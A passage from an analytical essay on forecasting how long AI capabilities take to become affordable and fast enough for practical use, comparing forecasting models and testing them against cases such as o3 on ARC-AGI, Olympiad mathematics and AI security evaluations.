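The opposite error is to start from human cost when the AI is already cheaper. If the AI can do the month-long projects for a tenth of what a person would cost in January 2028, the use in the example has no delay, but a forecaster who adds the standard gap from human cost would still predict a delay until January 2029. The time horizon method allows for a lower starting cost, while the benchmarks and gaps method does not. Checking the starting cost is more important with METR's newer, longer horizons, because the 2025 finding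 that agents cost far less than people came from much shorter tasks.

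## Building cost and speed into the forecasting model itself

A forecaster who adds cost as a separate stage can easily count it twice. Forecasters can instead build the cost limit into the model by including it in the definition of the milestone, restricting the number of chips the AI runs on, or comparing the AI's cost with wages for each task.

### A milestone that includes the limit

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 timing model in December 2025, accounts for cost and speed through compute budgets rather than a separate cost-and-speed gap. The Automated Coder has a budget of 5% of the company's compute, and later milestones have budgets too. The *Superhuman AI Researcher* must choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, using 1% of the compute, and must also qualify as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project gave coding the larger budget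 because companies currently devote more human labour to it.

The December version estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend to the horizon the forecaster thinks such a system would need. It then adjusts for changes in the growth of compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling comes more easily than the last. The calculation doesn't include a token price, so the 5% limit affects the date only through the forecaster's guess at the necessary horizon.

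One reader imagined an Automated Coder that existed in 2031 but that companies could afford only in 2035. Lifland replied that the milestone would then fall in 2035. That settles the definition of the milestone, but the reader's objection still has some force here because the model could still give the wrong date.

METR's trend has no cost limit. If the longest horizons depended on runaway spending, the model would still extend the trend and output 2031 as the date of the Automated Coder, and a forecaster would have to change an input to get 2035. Lifland said he would assume a slower doubling time than his median of 5.5 months if he thought much of the recent progress came from spending more on inference.

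Suppose the Automated Coder is eight doublings away and each doubling takes 5.5 months. It would then arrive in 44 months. A forecaster who thinks rising spending has made the trend look too fast might use 7 months instead, which adds a year. To add the reader's four-year wait, the doubling time would have to be 11.5 months. An adjustment for cost made this way looks like an opinion about how fast AI improves.

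### Why Lifland expects a short wait

Lifland mainly argues that abilities usually arrive with a better model rather than through enormous spending on an old one. On METR's chart of horizon against tokens, GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about 10 minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. GPT-5 is slightly more expensive than GPT-4o for 10-minute tasks, but the improvement in cost for two-hour tasks is effectively infinite because GPT-4o can't do them at any price.

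This is good evidence against one kind of long delay, in which companies reach an ability years early by brute force and then wait for it to become affordable. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-5 itself costs on the longest tasks it can do. Ord and Redwood Research disputed that question, and the evidence in their dispute mostly favoured Lifland's view for software.

Lifland also expects very expensive abilities to become cheap quickly. He cites an Anthropic chart on which Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best SWE-bench Verified scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about two months earlier, with a fifth of the tokens. Opus cost 1 to 1.7 times as much per token, so the cost of reaching those scores fell three- to fivefold. At that rate, the cost would fall at least 600-fold in a year, which no broad price study supports. Lifland acknowledged that his example was a single data point. He also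 relied on Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how fast prices fall, which Epoch AI has since lowered.

The model's dates give a rough idea of how much a stricter requirement delays a milestone. With Lifland's settings, the December version put the Automated Coder in late 2030 and the much stricter superhuman coder in December 2031, about a year later. If costs fell tenfold a year, meeting a 900-fold tighter cost limit would take almost three years. The gap is shorter partly because, in the model, AI is speeding up research by then. The two dates are only loosely comparable, since the first is the median of many simulations and the second comes from a single run with every input at its median.

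### Uplift and revenue as indirect measures of cost

In August 2026, the forecasters added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. Their favourite uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives the median inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, as an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

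The calculation explicitly accounts for efficiency in one place, the uplift from an Automated Coder. In the full model, this uplift is 32. The forecasters chose 20 for the simple version because a company could use AI for coding even where it is less efficient than people, a possibility the full model leaves out. Using 32 would make the date about three and a half months later.

Measured uplift also depends on cost and speed, because engineers work faster only if their company can afford to run the AI and it answers before they lose patience. An AI that needed $100,000 of computation for each small fix would add almost nothing to uplift, even if it could fix anything. In this version, the forecasters also calculate the capability level at which AI alone would meet the definition, instead of guessing a time horizon, so the compute limit affects the forecast more directly.

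However, uplift measures time saved without counting the money spent to save it. A company can raise uplift by giving each engineer more computation every month. If that explains part of the trend, the trend will slow once coding agents are using all the chips allocated to them.

The current level of uplift is also hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by almost a year, about as much as many forecasters would add for cost.

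The other new method extrapolates the relationship between AI capability and the leading developer's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, then find when the trend reaches that figure. Customers pay for AI only when it is worth its price, so an ability that costs too much to use brings in little money. But revenue also rises when a developer widens its profit margin or moves chips from research to customers, and the forecasters adjust for these only by judgement.

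All three methods gave similar dates. This is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

### The latest dates

In August 2026, the forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
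|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians had changed substantially in eight months. Lifland's had been mid-2032 in December. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's April update, and then to November 2027.

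The forecasts changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If the December 2025 definitions still apply, the Automated Coder must arrive by then too.

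Their methods give dates more than a year apart. The AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup, gives a median of February 2027. A straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing experiments gives July or September 2027, and a trend in how much AI helps research staff gives mid-2028.

This evidence is more informative about cost than a benchmark score. Anthropic achieved the speedup on chips it had, so the AI must already have been cheap and fast enough to use on a large scale. The measurement is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. It also shows only that today's partial help is affordable. An AI that replaces every researcher would also have to do the remaining tasks, which are likely to be the ones on which current AI is least efficient.

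### When there are too few chips

A low cost per task doesn't guarantee that enough chips exist to do all of the work. Some models avoid the question by assuming that AI labour is always plentiful. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes progress in AI software with this equation:

growth in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

*S* is software efficiency, *L* is human research labour, *C* is compute, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents set how much each input contributes and how quickly further gains get harder to find. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets *L* / (1 − *f*) of human labour. METR leaves out the AI's own labour, reasoning that people work more slowly than AI and will therefore be the bottleneck.

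That simplification also depends on cost. At 99% automation, a company with 1,000 researchers has all of them working on the last 1% of tasks, so those tasks get 100 times as much labour as before. For people to remain the bottleneck, the AI must also supply at least 100 times the former labour on the other 99%, which is the work of 99,000 people. A company that spends $500 million a year on running this AI can afford about $5,000 for each person's work, roughly a hundredth of what the Automated Coder definition allowed the same company. The simplification assumes that AI labour will be this cheap, which may well be true by 2032.

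Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, explicitly includes chips in the model. Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable for organisations and that they could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. AI can *perform* a task once it is good enough, but *automating* the task also requires enough compute to replace everyone who does it.

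The calculation starts with training. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to perform every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to perform a fifth of them. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If it grew about 3.2-fold a year, Davidson's rough estimate for human investment alone, closing the gap would take eight years. Modelling that investment more carefully raises the estimate to about 12 years, but adding the effects of AI automation cuts it to about five. When Davidson also allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the median is about three years.

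A large supply of chips can also bring automation forward, because an AI model that hasn't had enough training for a task may still manage it by using much more computation each time it runs. Davidson's median for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the median from an older forecasting model with the same training requirements, partly because Davidson allowed for this tradeoff.

Davidson considered it a reasonable simplification to assume that enough copies can run soon after the AI becomes able to do the work. This makes sense if training takes a huge amount of compute, because a world able to do such a training run has a great many chips. The assumption is less safe if capable AI arrives early, because there will be far fewer chips in 2027 than in 2043, although better algorithms may let each chip do more. According to the AI Futures Project, updating Davidson's model with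 recent compute growth and algorithmic progress moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson's simulation also ignores delays between developing an AI and deploying it. Partly to allow for these delays, Davidson raised the 90th percentile for the whole transition from 12.5 to 20 years by judgment. The simulation has running costs built in, but Davidson accounted for some of the delay before practical use by adjusting the results afterwards.

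### How GATE counts digital workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy that builds on Davidson's approach. For each task that AI can do, it calculates the number of *digital workers*, meaning the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of work:

digital workers = compute available for running the task / compute required per worker

The second quantity depends on how well trained the best model is. If the largest training run so far is big enough for the task, each worker needs only a minimum amount of compute, which is higher for harder tasks. If the training run is too small, the requirement rises:

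compute per worker = minimum × (training compute the task needs / largest training run)^m

The exponent *m* sets how steeply the running cost rises for an undertrained model. If that cost exceeds a certain multiple of the minimum, the task is impossible.

These two equations produce a first demonstration and a later fall in cost. In an invented case, *m* is 1, the highest possible multiple is 100, and the largest training run grows tenfold a year in effective compute. AI can first do the task when the largest run reaches a hundredth of the size the task needs, and each digital worker then uses 100 times the minimum requirement. The multiple falls to 10 after one year and to 1 after two. Anyone who needs the task done at the minimum requirement therefore waits two years after AI can first do it, even though the forecaster never adds a delay. Cheaper computation would reduce the cost in dollars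 further.

The first equation shows how a shortage of chips can delay automation even when AI can do a task cheaply. Suppose an AI can do a kind of office work that 50 million people now do for $30 an hour. One chip does the work of two people and rents for $2 an hour, so the AI costs $1 per hour of human work. On cost alone, it is 30 times cheaper than it needs to be.

If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the job takes 100 billion hours a year. A chip that runs day and night does 17,520 hours of this work in a year, so replacing everyone takes about 5.7 million chips. If only a million are available for the job, AI can do 17.5% of it, and capacity has to grow 5.7-fold before AI can do all of it. Epoch AI measured 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents. At that rate, the increase takes about 14 months if this job's share of the total stays the same.

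Meanwhile, the price would rise above $1 as employers who now pay $30 an hour bid for the scarce chips. They would still save money at any rental price below $60 per chip-hour. A forecast based on the cost before this demand appeared would therefore hold for the first few buyers but not for the economy as a whole.

In *GATE*, training uses the same chips as digital workers, so a larger training run leaves less compute for those workers today but reduces the compute each one needs on hard tasks. The model also makes it costly to expand computing capacity quickly. Better software immediately improves the output of every existing chip, while better hardware helps only as companies buy it.

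The AI Futures Project reports that *GATE*'s median settings give full automation in 2034. The model assumes that a planner allocates all investment and compute to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Real companies may keep chips for their own research or sell them to the highest bidder, so a particular industry could wait longer for automation than the model implies.

### Comparing AI with wages, task by task

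Total supply matters less to a single firm than whether AI would do a given task more cheaply than its staff. The best-known attempt to answer that question across many tasks, a 2024 MIT study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, found that automation was worthwhile for only 23% of vision-heavy work. Its method uses a forecast of AI costs to estimate when each task will become cheaper to automate than to leave to people. The more slowly costs fall, the later each remaining task reaches that point.

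*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from some of the same researchers, drops the assumption that a firm must automate a task completely or not at all. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people handle whatever the AI leaves uncertain. Higher accuracy saves more human time, but each gain needs much more data, training or model size than the last. The firm stops improving accuracy when the next gain would cost more than the wages it would save.

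Li and colleagues estimated these costs from experiments in which they gave existing vision models extra training. They applied the results to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 experts how accurate the work had to be. For a single firm, automation was economically worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. This study and the one that produced the 23% estimate use different methods, so the lower figure isn't evidence that automation has become less attractive.

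The option of partial automation can delay full automation by years. Here is an invented task that costs a firm $200,000 a year in wages:

| System | Yearly cost of the AI | Wages saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the easy cases | $20,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Handles most cases | $60,000 | $170,000 | $110,000 |
| Replaces the staff completely | $400,000 | $200,000 | −$200,000 |

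The firm should buy the middle system. As AI gets cheaper, the full replacement eventually costs less than the original staff. But by then the firm has only a few people left to replace, who already use a cheap AI, and replacing them saves only another $30,000 a year. The cost of every system has to fall about 11-fold before the full replacement is worth the extra expense.

| Yearly fall in cost | Full automation beats staff without AI | Full automation beats staff with AI |
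|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 37 months | 131 months |
| 2x | 12 months | 42 months |
| 10x | 4 months | 13 months |

Job-loss forecasts that use the ordinary wage as the cost requirement will therefore be too early for tasks like this one. The slowest rate in the table could apply to specialised systems, because people may have to collect and label the data, and their time doesn't get cheaper as fast as computation does.

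Li and colleagues argue that partial automation will often be permanent. The invented case gives a reason to doubt this, because if the costs of all three systems keep falling by the same factor, full automation eventually replaces partial automation wherever full automation is possible. Partial automation lasts only if costs stop falling or the AI remains unable to do some part of the task.

The 11% figure also depends heavily on who pays for development. A system that costs $1 million to build is not worth building for a firm that would save $250,000 over the system's lifetime. If 100 similar firms share it, each pays $10,000. Li and colleagues found that the share of pay worth automating rises sharply when one service can supply the whole economy. General-purpose models already spread their development costs over millions of customers. For work these models can do without special training,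 the firm-level figure is probably much too low, and the cost of running and checking the AI matters more than the cost of building it.

### Choosing between a separate gap and a built-in limit

If a forecast treats cost and speed as a separate gap, anyone can see how many months the gap adds and substitute a different number. That is how the mistake in the AI 2027 estimate was found. But the forecaster has to know exactly which costs the starting trend already includes, and two people can easily disagree about that.

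A built-in limit removes the need to line up two stages, but it makes the size of the adjustment hard to see. A reader can't tell from Lifland's median of January 2030 how much earlier he would expect the same abilities without a limit on compute, or how far to move the date if costs fall half as fast as he expects. The limit may also be part of the definition but have no effect on the numbers, as could happen when a forecaster extends a trend without a cost limit to a milestone that has one.

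The affordable time horizon avoids both problems for software because it applies the limit to each test result before a trend is fitted. It requires records of what every run cost, which are rare outside METR's tests.

Where such records don't exist, forecasters whose model has a built-in limit can run it once with that limit and once with a much looser one. For the Automated Coder, they might compare limits of 5% and 50% of the company's compute. The difference between the two resulting dates is the model's implied delay for cost, which they can check against the basic formula. If costs fall tenfold a year, loosening the limit tenfold should bring the date forward by about a year, or by less if AI is already speeding up research. If the date doesn't change, the limit isn't affecting the forecast.

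## Checking the method against past capabilities

The basic delay formula would have predicted delays about two to four times too long for two famous AI results. Both were very expensive or slow when they first appeared but became usable within 19 months. Two results from 2026 had no delay for the users most likely to pay. Four cases are too few to correct the formula, but they suggest how much wider a forecaster's range should be.

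### Cost: o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports how a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six attempts at each puzzle, the preview solved 75.7%, at $26 and 1.3 minutes per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5%, at $4,560 and 13.8 minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle, so $5 is a natural cost requirement.

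The higher score was first demonstrated on 20 December 2024. On 31 July 2026, a small Chinese model scored 89.0% for 2 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The cost had fallen 228,000-fold in 19 months, or about 2,100-fold a year.

The cost probably fell below $5 some time before that. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% in December 2025 at about 1/390 of the o3 preview's cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. That is about $12 per puzzle, which is still too expensive, but another model could have met the requirement at any time in the next seven months. The delay was therefore at most 19 months. The cost fell 912-fold in that time, from $4,560 to $5, or at least 69-fold a year on average.

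The formula gives a delay of 36 months if costs fall tenfold a year and 51 months if they fall fivefold. Even the 50-fold rate from Epoch AI's 2025 study, which later evidence has undermined, gives 21 months.

The starting cost was also uncertain. The o3 preview never went on sale, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the prices of other models, and revised the estimate twice. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports the first revision, from about $3,000 per puzzle to perhaps $30,000. The current figure uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

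| Date of estimate | Cost per puzzle | Fall needed to reach $5 | Delay at 10x a year | Delay at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $3,000 | 600-fold | 33 months | 48 months |
| March 2025 | about $30,000 | 6,000-fold | 45 months | 65 months |
| December 2025 | $4,560 | 912-fold | 36 months | 51 months |

A forecaster who used the March figure would have added a year or more to the delay. However, every figure in the table gives too long a delay, and the rate contributed more to the error than the choice of figure did.

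ARC Prize's revisions also left one row of its results inconsistent with the others. For 400 public puzzles at the cheaper setting, the page lists a total of $66,772, ten times the $6,677 that Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* on the day of the announcement. But the run used 111 million tokens, which would cost about $8,900 at o3-pro's price. Starting costs taken from published tables are therefore worth checking by multiplying the tokens by the price.

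The formula probably failed because the 87.5% score depended on brute force. Going from six attempts to 1,024 took 172 times as much computation and added only 12 percentage points. A somewhat better model could gain those points without the extra attempts, causing the sort of sudden drop in cost we would expect from METR's note on score and spending.

The formula does better on the cheaper result. The cost has to fall 5.2-fold, from $26 to $5, so the formula gives a delay of 9 to 12 months. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the best public model ARC Prize had tested as of April 2025 scored only 53%. So the actual delay for a score of 75.7% was between 4 and 19 months.

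A stricter quality standard would change the answer again. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A buyer who wanted that accuracy for $5 would not have accepted a model that got one puzzle in nine wrong, even at 2 cents.

### Speed: the International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, get two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six and scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) says the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. People first had to translate the problems into a formal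 mathematical language.

A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It worked directly from the official wording and finished within the 4.5-hour limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

Cutting the time from 72 hours to 4.5 requires a 16-fold gain in speed. The delay was 12 months, so speed rose at least 16-fold in a year, or 48-fold if each problem gets only a third of the 4.5-hour session.

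The earlier estimate, derived from Erdil's rules, was that speed rises roughly 1.9-fold to 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, a 16-fold gain takes 28 to 52 months. At fivefold a year, the top of the wider range suggested for forecasts, it would still take 21 months.

Google DeepMind met the time limit mainly by changing its method. AlphaProof searched for proofs that a computer could check, and kept training during the contest on variations of the problems. Deep Think instead reasoned in ordinary language and explored several possible solutions at once. A forecast based on trends in chip speed or model size would not have accounted for that change.

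Some signs of it were visible in 2024. Google DeepMind also tried a system that worked in ordinary language on that year's problems and called the results very promising. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who helped score the 2024 solutions, expected the times to come down "as efficiency gains are made", according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*. A forecaster could have listed the slow steps in the 2024 system and checked whether any rival method avoided them.

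Gowers also pointed out that human contestants would have scored higher with three days per problem. Calling the 2024 result silver-medal standard therefore applies the contestants' score threshold to the machine but not their time limit, while the 2025 result met both.

This case can't show how cost changed, because Google DeepMind published no cost for either system. Exploring several solutions at once saves time by using more computation, so the faster system may well have cost more. Because the Olympiad happens only once a year, a system that could earn a silver medal within the time limit might also have existed months before July 2025 without a contest to demonstrate it. Google DeepMind planned to give the Deep Think model to selected testers before its paying subscribers, so outside users had to wait longer than 12 months.

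### Abilities that were affordable on arrival

Some abilities have no expensive early period. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute has built in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

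The AI's starting cost of $168 would pay for about 67 minutes of a security expert's time at $150 an hour. For a company testing its own defences, the AI was cheaper than an expert from the first day, unless the expert could do the job in about an hour or less. The required cost was above the starting cost, so the formula gives no delay.

The figure is also more reliable than those from most first demonstrations, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That puts its true success rate above about 73% with 95% confidence. If the average run cost about as much as the median one, each success cost at most about $230 on average.

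Real networks may be harder. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But even if a test on a real network cost ten times as much, that would equal about 11 hours of an expert's time, which many companies could afford.

Whether $168 is affordable depends on the user. It is trivial for a government and within reach of a lone criminal with $1,000. But the public version of the model has safeguards that the tested version lacked, so the criminal's obstacle is access, and a forecast of falling prices would not predict when that obstacle will disappear. A security firm that wanted to test every client's network each night for $5 each would still have to wait for the cost to fall 34-fold, which would take 18 months if costs fell tenfold a year and 26 months if they fell fivefold.

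The result supports Lifland's view that new abilities usually come from a better model rather than from enormous spending on an old one. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt on the same network. AISI might have got it to succeed with a far larger budget, but nobody has shown that this was possible.

An easier network gave a similar result in April 2026. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A run of 100 million tokens on that network cost about $85 with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a run with Mythos Preview cost five times as much, each success would have cost about $1,400. An expert would need 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at $150 an hour.

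A much larger bill can also be affordable. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

For a standards body, a large technology company or a government, $100,000 is a low price for a result it needs only once. The same money buys about 670 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, and two years of expert review had not found the weakness. A student with $1,000 to spend would have to wait for the price to fall 100-fold, which takes two years if it falls tenfold a year and almost three if it falls fivefold.

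The HAWK attack was much cheaper to check than another result in the same report. Anthropic could run the attack from start to finish, so confirming it was comparatively easy. The other result, a theoretical improvement in attacking a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, also cost about $100,000 to find. But two researchers, neither a cryptography expert, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If they worked 300 hours at $150 an hour, checking added $45,000 to the cost.

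Forecasters who routinely add a year for cost would have predicted both the network and HAWK a year too late. The formula avoids this error only if they know the starting cost, which nobody could measure before the first success.

### Why these cases may mislead

All four results are famous, which biases the sample toward fast progress. An ability that was expensive when first demonstrated and stayed expensive attracts little attention, so a forecaster looking for test cases will rarely find it. A forecaster can correct for this by listing the first demonstrations from a past period before looking up what happened to them, and keeping the ones that are still too expensive.

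Suppose such a list has ten abilities from two years ago. Six became affordable after 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, and four are still too expensive. The median delay of the six is 10.5 months. The median of all ten is 16.5 months, because the other four delays are all longer than 24 months. Leaving those four out would make the typical delay look about a third shorter than it was.

Less famous comparisons can give much slower rates of cost decline. On AISI's easier network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. The Decoder puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 for GLM-5.2. Over seven months, that drop is equivalent to a fall of only 2.9-fold a year.

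That rate can vary greatly with the choice of successor. The same run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* says that both open models perform similarly to closed models from four to seven months earlier. If V4-Pro also matched Opus 4.5 on this network after seven months, the cost fell at a rate of about 1,500-fold a year. Forecasters should therefore compare success rates on the exact task before using two prices to calculate how fast costs fell.

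Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in ability. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the product was a different model from the preview and had less computation available for each question. ARC Prize found that the released version solved 41% of the puzzles at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100. Someone who dated practical use from o3's release would have credited the product with an ability only the preview had shown.

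Developers can also train for a benchmark. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. To test companies' models, ARC Prize has to send its unpublished puzzles to their servers, although it sets conditions on how they use the data. In The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, an observer objects that one successful system's approach is specific to these puzzles and may not transfer to real work. If so, the price of reaching a given score fell faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

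DeepSeek V4 Flash also scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, at 4 cents per puzzle. The released o3 had scored under 3% on that set. DeepSeek V4 Flash therefore did more than memorize the old test, and some general skill at such puzzles clearly became cheap. These results don't show that other kinds of reasoning also became cheap.

List prices are another weak point, because a provider may charge less than a model costs to run. In the o3 case, this affects the rate of decline much more than the date. If DeepSeek's true cost were ten times its price, a puzzle would cost 20 cents, still far below $5, but the yearly fall in cost would be about 500-fold instead of about 2,100-fold.

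Hindsight can also influence the choice of requirement. The $5 limit came from ARC Prize's own page in December 2024, but this section applies it to the 87.5% score rather than the 75.7% score. That choice was made after the outcome was known, and it determines whether the formula looks bad or good. ARC Prize avoided this problem with its Grand Prize by committing in 2024 to run the contest until somebody produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%. The best contest entry in 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026.

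Forecasters can test themselves in the same way by writing down a prediction before the outcome is known. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with interactive games, at a total cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Suppose the requirement is the same score for $10,000, the cost limit for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The formula gives a delay of five to seven months, which means a date between February and April 2027.

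A specialised system may already have beaten the predicted date. The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% in results published on 4 December, three months after GPT-6 Astra's run. ARC Prize limits contest entries to a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, according to the leaderboard page. The contest uses its own hidden games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The prediction remains useful for general-purpose models, which were not built specifically for this test.

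### Widening the range

The method predicted delays that were too long in both the o3 and Olympiad cases, so the fast end of the range needs the larger change. For long agent tasks, the range suggested earlier was a 2-fold to 15-fold yearly fall in cost. Raising the upper limit to 70-fold, about the lowest rate that fits the o3 case, would cut the shortest delay for a 30-fold fall from 15 months to 10. For speed, the range of 1.3-fold to 5-fold a year could extend to 16-fold, the lowest rate that fits the Olympiad case, which would cut the shortest delay for a 30-fold gain from 25 months to 15.

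The central estimate should move less. Both cases are famous successes on tests that developers were trying hard to beat, and much of the o3 preview's cost came from a brute-force setting that few users would choose. If a forecaster's starting cost comes from a similar run, with hundreds of attempts for a few extra points, there is good reason to use a faster rate. If it comes from an ordinary run, 5-fold to 10-fold a year is still a sensible central estimate for short questions.

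Forecasters should leave the slow end of the forecast unchanged. These cases exclude abilities that are still too expensive, so they can't show that long delays are rare. For a task that few developers compete on, or one where people must check every result, forecasters should also allow some chance that the cost never falls to the required level.

When nobody has yet demonstrated an ability, the forecast also needs a separate probability of no delay. For example, a forecaster might give an ability a 40% chance of being affordable when it first appears and a 60% chance of needing a 30-fold fall in cost, which would take a median of 24 months (80% range 10 to 59). If the time for that fall follows a lognormal distribution, the median delay across both cases is about 12 months, with a one in ten chance of a delay longer than 47 months.

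The 40% figure is made up, and four hand-picked cases aren't enough to estimate a better one. Forecasters no longer need the figure after the first demonstration, because they can then tell from the starting cost whether there is any delay to predict.
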